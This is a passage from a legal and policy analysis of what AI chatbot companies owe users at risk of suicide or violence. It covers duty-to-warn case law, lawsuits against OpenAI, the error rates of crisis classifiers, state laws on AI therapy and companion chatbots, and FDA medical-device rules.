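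The court found that the campus police had no such duty because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tatiana, even though they knew about the threat and had held him. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can argue that it is more like the police than the therapist, since it received alarming information about someone it was not treating. That is a good argument, but a company whose assistant talks to a user every day for months, and which keeps supplying the product, is more involved than officers who met Poddar once.

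An app presented as a therapist is closer to the psychologist, but the legal standard is still hard to apply because it depends on the skill that members of a profession ordinarily have, and software belongs to no profession. A court might hold the company to a human therapist's standard because it presented the app as one, or it might decide that no professional relationship existed because no professional was involved.

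*Tarasoff* is much less useful to the family of a user who dies by suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend it to self-harm. A psychiatrist can still commit malpractice by treating a suicidal patient badly, but does not have to tell the family what the patient said in confidence. The state's evidence code lets therapists disclose such information when a patient is dangerous to himself, but they have no general obligation to do so.

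### Counsellors who are not therapists

The closest precedent for a suicidal user of a general-purpose assistant is a lawsuit against a church. Kenneth Nally, who was 24, talked to pastors at Grace Community Church in Los Angeles County about his depression. In March 1979, after a suicide attempt, he told two of them separately that he was sorry he had survived. They assumed the hospital knew his state of mind, and they told nobody. He died by suicide within three weeks, and his parents sued.

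In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California rejected an appeal court's ruling that counsellors who are not therapists, whether religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to professionals. It held that foreseeing a suicide, or knowing that someone is in danger, does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. California courts had imposed that duty on hospitals that had the patient in their care, but the pastors who counselled Nally had no control over his surroundings. The judges also worried that a duty to refer would stifle free and religious counselling, and would deter people who feared being committed if they confided in someone.

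The family's case was weak on causation too. Five physicians and a psychiatrist examined Nally in his last weeks, and the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits. His parents had turned down a psychiatrist's offer to have him committed involuntarily.

This case is probably the best precedent in California for the maker of a general-purpose assistant. If pastors who knew a man personally had no duty to refer him, it is hard to see why a company would have one to a stranger who typed similar words into its software. But some of the court's reasoning doesn't apply to chatbots. The court wanted to protect "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", and ChatGPT is a commercial product. A company also lacks a pastor's claim to religious freedom. The court's concern about deterring people from seeking help does apply, since some users may confide in a chatbot because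 it cannot have them committed.

The majority in *Nally* left open whether counsellors who "hold themselves out as professionals" could be liable. Justice Kaufman, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought the pastors had done so. Their training guide listed suicide, mania and schizophrenia among the problems a biblical counsellor could handle. He would have required them to recognise the limits of their competence and advise Nally to see a medical professional.

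A company that markets its app as a therapist fits this exception much better than the maker of a general-purpose assistant. A character that claims to be a licensed therapist, like one that Sewell Setzer talked to, is a harder case if another user wrote it, because the company can say that it didn't make the claim. Either way, companies have a reason to keep saying that their chatbots are not therapists.

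Kaufman's duty would also be easy to satisfy. One sentence telling the user to see a professional might be enough, and the bare referral in the cover-letter example contained little more than that.

### When protection creates a duty

A person with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), the Supreme Court of California considered private contractors whose work might have affected a danger on public property. The court explained that someone who undertakes a service for another may be liable to third parties if carelessness in performing it increased the risk to them, if the service was meant to fulfil a duty owed to them, or if the harm came from someone's reliance on it.

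In a California appeal court case, a woman named Demirelli made a similar argument about security guards. She argued that the owner of a shopping centre had assumed a duty to her by hiring a security company to stop horseplay. Quoting an earlier decision, the judges explained that an undertaking supports a duty only if it increased the risk to the other person or the other person reasonably relied on it.

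A suicide classifier is a little like those guards. A user who doesn't know it exists can't rely on it, and if it misses his message, he is usually no worse off than without it. Under this test, a company should not acquire a duty merely by running one.

A company's promises change this. A mother who links her son's account to hers because the company promises to alert her if he shows signs of acute distress may stop checking his phone. If no alert comes, she has relied on the service in the way the rule describes. Someone who gives up a place on a therapist's waiting list because an app advertises crisis monitoring could make a similar argument. *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) cites OpenAI's parental-controls page in its first footnote, so at least one plaintiff is already paying attention to these promises.

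The legally safest course for a company would therefore be to monitor users without publicizing it and to promise little. That would be bad for families, because parents can't turn on alerts they don't know about.

### The Florida State University suit

In May 2026, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, as Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She alleges that the gunman told ChatGPT he was lonely and depressed, and that it advised him to find a therapist but gave him a suicide hotline only twice in reply to numerous questions about suicide. According to Claims Journal (2026), she also alleges that he discussed mass shootings, the lethality of his weapons and the busiest times at the student union, and that the chatbot neither flagged nor escalated the conversations.

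OpenAI has said publicly that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". In its motion to dismiss, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

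Her suit involves two kinds of warning. Product liability law may require a maker to warn the public that its product is dangerous, while a rule like the one in *Tarasoff* may require a defendant to warn someone that a particular person is dangerous. She accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the public about ChatGPT's risks, and a court could accept that claim without deciding that the company should have called the campus police.

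The argument for a duty to call the police faces several obstacles. No individual victim was identifiable in advance, although the campus arguably was. California decisions do not bind a court applying Florida law, and a Florida appeal court declined to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). The widow may do better with *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), under which a defendant owes a duty if its own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. She would have to persuade the court that ChatGPT contributed to the danger rather than only failing to report it.

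OpenAI claims that it could not have known, but how much it could have known depends partly on the software it chose to build. A chatbot company can build a system that connects what a user says in March with what he says in April, even though a library can't be expected to make such connections between what someone borrows and what he later asks.

Other plaintiffs are making similar arguments. In *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, Cross (2026) reported in August on a second suit over the shooting. Florida accuses OpenAI in its complaint of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

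### How a flag becomes evidence

Jane Doe's suit against OpenAI shows why a company might fear its own detection system. According to the complaint that Edelson filed for her, an automated system flagged her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and OpenAI deactivated it. The company rejected his appeal the same day, but the next day it told him it had made a mistake, apologised and restored his access.

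In November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, named the man, described the fake psychological reports he was producing about her, and asked for a permanent ban. A support agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more and that he went on to threaten her life. She did not have the chat logs when she sued, and much of her account of OpenAI's conduct comes from emails the man copied her on, so the company may still have an explanation.

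Her lawyers use each of these events as proof that OpenAI knew this man was dangerous. They even argue that a weapons category suggests weapons content is widespread on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had never built the category, the lawyers would have had to find another way to show that it knew he was dangerous.

Doe's position is stronger than the widow's in one respect, because OpenAI allegedly had her name and her own description of the danger. But she hardly needed a warning that he was dangerous. The company might have helped her by suspending the account, keeping it suspended and telling the police.

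Judge Kahn's order of 13 April 2026 kept the account suspended until 6 May and required OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That statement is hard to reconcile with the November exchange Doe describes. A temporary restraining order doesn't settle whether a company has a duty to protect a user's target, but this one shows that a judge can impose a particular precaution before that question is decided.

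A company could respond to suits like Doe's by monitoring conversations less. It could run fewer classifiers, keep records for a shorter time or give reviewers less discretion. Some of these changes would also protect users' privacy, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether the company made them for that reason or to avoid holding evidence.

Ignoring signs of danger is a poor defence, however, because the duty in *Tarasoff* covers dangers a therapist should have recognised as well as those the therapist did recognise. Justice Mosk objected to this and would have allowed the case only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. His approach would have given therapists a reason not to investigate, which the majority's rule largely removes.

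The same principle applies to ordinary negligence. A company that knows some users will be suicidal, and makes no reasonable effort to find out what its product says to them, may be careless for that reason alone. OpenAI's own estimate makes the general risk hard to deny. The company can still dispute whether it knew about a particular user, but a classifier makes that harder. Companies do have an incentive not to look for danger, but it is strongest for those that expect to do nothing about the danger they find.

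### Why most flags would be wrong

A duty to act on every flag would be hard to manage because most flags would probably be wrong. The hypothetical classifier from earlier, whose error rates are invented, catches 95% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table applies it to 800 million weekly users, using OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for the share at risk.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
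|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1.14 million | 0.06 million | 1.2 million |
| Not at risk | 7.99 million | 790.81 million | 798.8 million |

The classifier produces about 9.13 million flags a week, of which 1.14 million, or roughly one in eight, are correct. Most flags are false even though the classifier isn't especially bad, because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, and even a small error rate among them produces millions of false flags.

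Human review would help, but if each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 19,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week. If those reviewers passed on 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, almost three-quarters of the cases they passed on would be real, but they would still pass on about 400,000 people a week who were not at risk.

The company could make the classifier stricter. If it flagged only 0.1% of people who were not at risk and 70% of those who were, about half of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 360,000 people at risk every week, and a plaintiff's lawyer could later ask why the company had chosen that setting.

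Even a correct flag means only that someone showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most people who show these signs will not die by suicide that week, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will.

The court in *Tarasoff* faced a smaller version of this problem. Professional bodies told it that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. Justice Clark's dissent cites a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court decision forced their transfer to such hospitals, only seven did or threatened anything in the following year serious enough to send them back. Many of the patients were still under hospital care, which weakens the study as evidence against psychiatrists' predictions. The majority accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives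 that might be saved.

That judgement was reasonable for a therapist who knows the patient and can phone someone discreetly, but it is much less convincing for a company that would make hundreds of thousands of mistaken calls a week about people it has never met.

### What companies do after a flag

The mildest response is to change the conversation. A company can show crisis resources or send the message to a safer model without telling anyone else. More intrusive responses bring in a human reviewer, then a parent or friend, and finally the police.

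In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detected a user who seemed to be planning to harm others, they sent the conversation to a small team of human reviewers who could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company might tell the police. It said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. California courts drew a similar line for therapists, who must sometimes act to protect other people but need not reveal that a patient is suicidal.

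OpenAI has different rules for teenagers. Under the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, reviewers look at possible signs of self-harm on a linked account and notify parents if they see acute distress. The company also said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. The trusted-contact feature would give adults a similar option.

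In February 2026, OpenAI came under pressure to report more to the police after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company said it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but decided the account did not meet its threshold for doing so. It then told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the shooting by early September. After those suits, a company will find it much easier to justify an unnecessary report than a missed one. OpenAI may have changed its rules again since February, and other companies set their own.

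Every step beyond the conversation takes away some of the user's privacy. Justice Clark cited a survey in which five out of seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who could not assure them of confidentiality. The majority thought such fears speculative, and noted that an earlier limit on confidentiality did not seem to have damaged therapy in California. Chatbot users may be more easily deterred because they can switch to another product. The law of therapist confidentiality doesn't clearly cover them, and Doe's case shows that a court can order a company to hand a user's conversations to the opposing party.

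Alerting the wrong person can also cause harm. A parent may be the reason a teenager is distressed, or may learn from the alert that the teenager is gay. Alerting a trusted contact is safer because the user chose that person, but this doesn't help users who have nobody to name, and a friend named as the contact may no longer be a friend when the alert is sent.

Sending police is the riskiest response. A company may have only an email address and an approximate location, so officers could go to the wrong home. If they find the right one, they may know little about the person except that software flagged him as dangerous and a reviewer agreed. Such visits can save a life, but they can also end in handcuffs, involuntary commitment or, at worst, a shooting.

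A company can easily defend calling the police about a specific and imminent threat to a named person. When a message about suicide is ambiguous, it is usually better to start by asking the user directly. A user who was flagged by mistake loses only a few seconds, and the answer from a user who is at risk gives the company information that a classifier could not provide.

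## State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

Courts have barely begun to decide what a chatbot company owes a user who may be in danger, but several states have already passed laws. Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 against AI that provides therapy or poses as a therapist. New York and California require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions. A company with users across the country has to comply with all of these laws.

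### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, "improve" could cover an assistant that talks a student through a panic attack. But the act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. The maker of a general-purpose assistant would presumably argue that it offers no therapy and, if that failed, rely on this exemption.

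Licensed professionals face stricter rules. They may use AI for scheduling and notes but may not let it conduct "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. This definition covers only clinical or professional settings, so it doesn't prohibit ChatGPT from being kind to people in Illinois. A cautious company lawyer might still treat the definition as a list of things a chatbot should avoid.

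The law also bars professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Although the law is meant to protect patients, a clinic could break it by installing software that checks patients' messages for suicide risk between appointments, while a chatbot company that employs no therapists could run the same software.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) focuses more on what a company claims. An AI provider may not state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. It also may not "knowingly" cause the system to make such a claim. The word "knowingly" matters for a service like Character.AI, where users write many of the characters. A company that didn't know a particular character claimed to be a therapist would have a defence, at least until somebody reported the character.

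Nevada also bans any system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. This ban probably doesn't cover general-purpose assistants. But OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses to mental health prompts, and a lawyer for the state could call that specific programming. The argument is weak, but a cautious company might still keep clinicians from working on its training data, which would probably make the chatbot's replies worse.

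California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies the state's rules on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, so neither their advertising nor their chatbots may imply that a licensed human is providing the care, but it doesn't restrict the help itself. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, adds that California vetoed a separate bill on AI therapy and that, in June 2026, Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word and Vermont passed its own version.

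### Duties to refer a suicidal user

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm", according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service such as 988. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human.

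The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, imposes a similar duty. A company must keep a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of the protocol online. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services.

Both states' laws mainly require companies to have a protocol. A company whose reasonable protocol misses a particular message may not have violated the statute, although the user's family could still sue for negligence. California's statute explicitly preserves a company's other legal duties, so complying with it gives no immunity.

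The states differ more over which chatbots they cover. California's definition includes any system that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. This is broad enough that CalMatters (2025) uses ChatGPT as its example of a chatbot the law would affect. New York's definition instead depends on how the system behaves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Oregon uses a similar definition, based on behaviour such as remembering a user between sessions, starting emotional conversations and continuing to discuss personal matters.

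A company could try to stay outside such a definition by making its chatbot store no memory of users or never ask how they are. Both changes would reduce the risk of dependency, but they would also make the chatbot worse at detecting that a user's mood is deteriorating.

### Utah's conditions

Utah's House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, applies to chatbots that a company presents as able to help with mental health, or that a reasonable user would believe can help. Under the main conditions Moen lists, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks. The company also may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising.

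Utah also offers companies an affirmative defence, meaning one that the company has to prove. To use it, a company must write a safety policy, file it with the state, follow it, and document how it built the chatbot. The policy has to cover matters such as the role of licensed therapists in development and the response to a user at acute risk.

Utah's defence gives a company a reason to decide in advance what its chatbot should do in an emergency and to write it down. In the lawsuits against OpenAI, by contrast, the company's written rules mainly help the plaintiffs. The weakness of Utah's approach is that the company drafts the policy, so much depends on how critically anyone at the state reads it. The defence also probably wouldn't defeat an ordinary negligence suit by a family.

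### The laws compared

Many states have since passed their own laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026 and at least eight with laws aimed at mental health bots. All twelve companion laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to detect and refer users who express suicidal ideation. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

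The table lists the earlier laws first, then some of the main ones from 2026. Dates show when each law took or takes effect.

| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Penalty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 (August 2025) | Anyone offering therapy; licensed professionals who use AI | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | State licensing department |
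| Nevada AB 406 (July 2025) | AI providers, public schools, clinicians | No claim to be a therapist; no system specifically programmed for professional care | Up to $15,000 per violation by an AI provider | State health division |
| California AB 489 (January 2026) | Companies that develop or deploy AI | No suggestion that a licensed human provides the care | Penalties under existing licensing law | Licensing boards |
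| New York companion law (November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | Suicide protocol with referral; regular notice that the companion is not human | Up to $15,000 per day | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide protocol with referral; notice of AI where users might be misled | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone injured by a violation |
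| Utah HB 452 (May 2025) | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclosure of AI; no sale of users' data | Up to $2,500 per violation | Consumer protection division |
| Tennessee SB 1580 (July 2026) | Anyone advertising an AI system | No claim that it can act as a mental health professional | $5,000 per violation | The state; individuals through consumer law |
| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | Operators of AI companions | Referral, then further intervention if the user still expresses suicidal thoughts | $1,000 per violation or actual damages | Injured users |
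| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | Protocol that also covers eating disorders; no claim to be human | Remedies under the Consumer Protection Act | Attorney general; individuals |
| California SB 1119 (mostly July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots that children can use | Crisis protocol, time limits and content rules for under-18s | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
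| New York minors' law (January 2027) | Companion chatbots that talk to under-18s | Ban on about a dozen "unsafe" features | Damages, shutdown or destruction of data | Attorney general |

Who can collect a penalty matters more than its size. Mitrani reports in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that New York's maximum is $15,000 per day. That comes to about $5.5 million a year, a small sum for OpenAI or Meta. In California and Oregon, however, users can sue companies themselves, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the choice for companies under Oregon's law as "prevent or pay". Thousands of users could each claim $1,000 without an official having to decide that the case is worth bringing.

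### One message under three kinds of law

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot: "Four months until I can see a therapist. Can you do one of those thought records with me? I keep thinking the kids would do fine with just their dad." A thought record is a cognitive behavioural therapy exercise in which a person writes down a painful thought and examines the evidence for it. Her last sentence might be about custody or suicide.

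A company worried about the Illinois or Nevada law might have the chatbot tell the user that it cannot provide therapy and that she should see a licensed professional, even though she has just explained that she can't see one for four months. The reply is safe for the company because it doesn't offer a therapeutic exercise or suggest that the chatbot is qualified to lead one.

Under the New York and California laws, the reply depends on whether the company's system treats her last sentence as an expression of suicidal ideation. If it does, she gets a crisis line number. If it doesn't, the chatbot can start the thought record right away and treat the sentence as a worry about parenting. In either case, the company can reasonably argue that it complied.

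A mental health chatbot in Utah would first disclose that it is AI. It could then start the exercise and follow its filed policy. If clinicians had a real say in that policy, it would probably stop to ask what she meant about the children.

In every state, the reply should ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide. None of these laws appears to stop a general-purpose assistant from asking that and then either doing the exercise or helping her reach someone that night, though none clearly requires it to ask. The laws mostly affect which incomplete reply a company can defend most easily.

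### What a duty to refer leaves out

Peart and colleagues criticise the New York and California laws because they cover only expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and leave out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. A man who mentions over several weeks that he has stopped eating, given away his dog and lost interest in his work may never say anything that triggers either law. Lawmakers had reason to choose a narrower trigger, because companies can test for explicit statements and courts can recognise them. A duty to notice everything that might matter would be very hard to enforce and would require much closer monitoring of ordinary conversations.

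Where the duty applies, it encourages companies to refer too many people. An unnecessary referral carries no penalty under these statutes, while a missing one may lead to a claim for $1,000 or more. Washington's law also covers eating disorders, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may restrict harmless requests for nutrition advice because these are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones.

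A reporting clause in California's SB 243 could discourage companion chatbots from asking users about suicide. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". The legislature may have meant responses that encourage suicide, but the wording also fits a chatbot that asks someone whether they are suicidal, as suicide prevention trainers recommend. A company that took the clause literally would train its chatbot to give a crisis line number and change the subject.

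Companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made. This count doesn't show how many of the referred users were at risk or how many called a crisis line. It could rise because more users were in danger or because the company adjusted its classifier.

A user may also refuse the referral. Nepal and colleagues, who audited how chatbots respond to such refusals, wrote in October 2026 that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do. Oregon's law will come closest to doing so when it takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version, the Oregon Legislature's *A-Eng. SB 1546*, would have required the chatbot to keep giving referrals until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. A man who said he wasn't going to phone anyone would have received the number again after every such message, and could have stopped this most quickly by hiding how he felt.

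The final text of Oregon's law is much better. It requires a company to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what further intervention its chatbot provides when a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after a referral. The law doesn't define that intervention, so companies will have to guess at first. Even so, a company whose chatbot only repeats the referral number will need a clinician willing to say that this is best practice. Colorado and Georgia also require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues.

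California considered a more drastic rule in Assembly Bill 1988. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill would have paused a chat during a crisis until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. Unlike an automatic cut-off, this would have given the moderator some say in what happened next. But a suicidal user would have had to wait for the moderator, perhaps behind many people whose messages only looked alarming. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the bill as inactive by late August 2026.

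### Stricter rules for children

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Most of its rules start in July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If a company concludes that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or provide a quick way to connect to a crisis line. It can't notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it notifies a parent. These rules partly satisfy the Raines' request.

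The law also requires a company to keep the relevant records for at least three years after it notifies a parent or learns that a child died or was seriously harmed because of the conversations. In those cases, the company can no longer protect itself by deleting the records.

Other provisions limit what a chatbot can do for a distressed child. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support and, unless it is a regulated medical device, from attempting to treat a child's mental health. The default settings allow one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. The limits are sensible for a child who chats all evening with a fictional boyfriend, but the section contains no exception for a child who reaches them during a crisis. Companies will therefore have to design the handover to a crisis line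 carefully.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's existing rules for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start date, so as written it takes effect in January 2027, six months before the replacement rules.

In October, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans about a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Connecticut's approach is stricter. Tobey and colleagues report that it forbids offering a companion bot to minors if the bot is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, or of offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Almost any capable model can respond supportively to sadness, so some companies may decide that excluding minors is the safest course in Connecticut.

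### The reasons and the objections

Supporters of the therapy bans mostly make an argument about licensing. Representative Barbara Hernandez, quoted by the Illinois House Democrats (2025), compared an AI therapist to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers' association (NASW Nevada), similarly stresses that only licensed professionals may use protected clinical titles. The American Psychological Association had also urged federal regulators to look into chatbots that pose as therapists.

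A licence gives patients protections that a chatbot can't, because a licensed therapist has completed supervised training, owes the patient confidentiality and can lose the right to practise. That is a very good reason to stop an app from claiming to be a psychologist, but a weaker reason to stop it from leading a breathing exercise for someone who knows it is software. Professional bodies have an interest in who may do their members' work, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

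Supporters of the referral laws see them as a way to bring in human help. Dwight Holton, who runs the crisis line operator Lines for Life, said Oregon's bill tries to turn "a moment of crisis" into one of intervention and hope, according to Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026). A referral gives users who have told nobody else at least one way to reach a person.

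The main objection to the bans is that they limit access to treatment. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may deny residents a new form of "safe and effective treatment". This assumes that chatbots are safe and effective, which is disputed. The think tank has a stronger point about timing, because a company that can't offer a therapy chatbot in Nevada has less reason to run the trials that would show whether it works. Many people who can't get an appointment will also turn to a general-purpose assistant, whose makers may have tested it less thoroughly for this use than a specialist company would have.

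The industry group TechNet opposed SB 243, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, which campaign for child safety, withdrew their support over "industry-friendly exemptions", according to ArcaMax.

The free speech objection is strongest against rules about tone and content. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, though it allowed states to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. A state can probably require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, because that is a plain fact about the product. It will have more trouble defending a ban on "excessive praise", which Washington's law restricts for minors but does not define. A company might challenge such a rule in court, or it might make its chatbot colder towards all users.

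### Enforcement and the FTC inquiry

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have announced a penalty under the Illinois, Nevada, New York, California or Utah laws. Attorneys general have mostly used older statutes on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising, as PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported in July. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October did the same. Courts have already interpreted these older statutes, and prosecutors who use them don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a "companion".

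The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children and make money from users' engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published findings or brought a case from the inquiry. Such studies are often slow. The FTC began one on social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

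### Federal attempts to override the states

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress could use this power to replace most of the statutes described above but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. No court appears to have blocked any of the chatbot laws discussed here as of early December 2026. The order also asked officials to draft a national framework that would override state AI laws but leave child safety laws alone. Adam's Law might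 survive under that framework, but the referral duties for adults would be more likely to be overridden.

States have continued to legislate anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. According to Gluck and Fryc, by late August the House had passed the KIDS Act and two Senate bills on chatbots had cleared committee. Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy or companion chatbots in force as of 25 October.

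If Congress passes a law on chatbots, its effect on state rules will depend largely on how it words the clause on state law. A narrow clause would override only state rules that contradict the federal ones, while a broad clause could remove Oregon's requirement to consult clinical practice even if Congress put nothing in its place. If Congress preserved negligence claims, families could still sue, and companies would have to infer from jury verdicts what their chatbots should say to a suicidal adult.

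## Medical-device rules and the line between wellness and treatment

Congress has not passed a law on chatbots, but the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already covers software that treats illness. Under the Act, a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before anyone sells it. Software that only helps people relax is not a device. The same chatbot may or may not be a device, depending largely on how its maker describes it.

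### How software becomes a medical device

The FDA first looks at a product's intended use, which its regulations define as the company's "objective intent". The agency can infer this intent from labels, advertising, staff statements, the product's design, or how the company distributes it. Advertising usually matters most because it is the easiest to prove.

In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. *General Wellness* (2026), FDA guidance revised in January, explains the exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. An app may claim to manage stress or boost self-esteem, but a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder makes it a device. The FDA also accepts an intermediate claim, that tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". A company's lawyers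 can therefore change whether a product counts as a device by changing a few words in its claims.

The FDA also has discretion not to enforce its rules, and it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even if some are technically devices. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot that encourages a delusion would seem to meet the last condition, but the FDA's examples of danger are things like sunlamps, lasers and electrical stimulation of the brain. The test also matters less for software. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the statute itself excludes wellness software, while physical products depend on the agency's discretion. Congress let the FDA regulate some other kinds of excluded software that are likely to cause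 serious harm, but not wellness software.

Under a separate policy, the FDA chooses not to enforce its medical-device rules against some apps that help people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition practise coping skills. The agency can reverse that decision, and it has not checked that these apps work.

If a company's software is a medical device and isn't covered by the FDA's enforcement discretion, the company generally has three routes to market. Under the 510(k) route, it shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If the product has low or moderate risk but no such predecessor, the company can make a De Novo request, asking the FDA to create a new category with its own safety requirements. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

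### One chatbot sold three ways

Suppose a company sells one chatbot under three names, with the same model and the same replies. It markets the first as a companion that is always there to talk, the second as help with everyday stress, and the third as a treatment for major depressive disorder.

| Version | Probable status | Evidence the FDA would want before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Not a device | None |
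| Everyday stress | Not a device, if every claim stays within wellness | None |
| Treatment of depression | Device, probably through De Novo | Clinical trials, safety testing and a plan for monitoring after launch |

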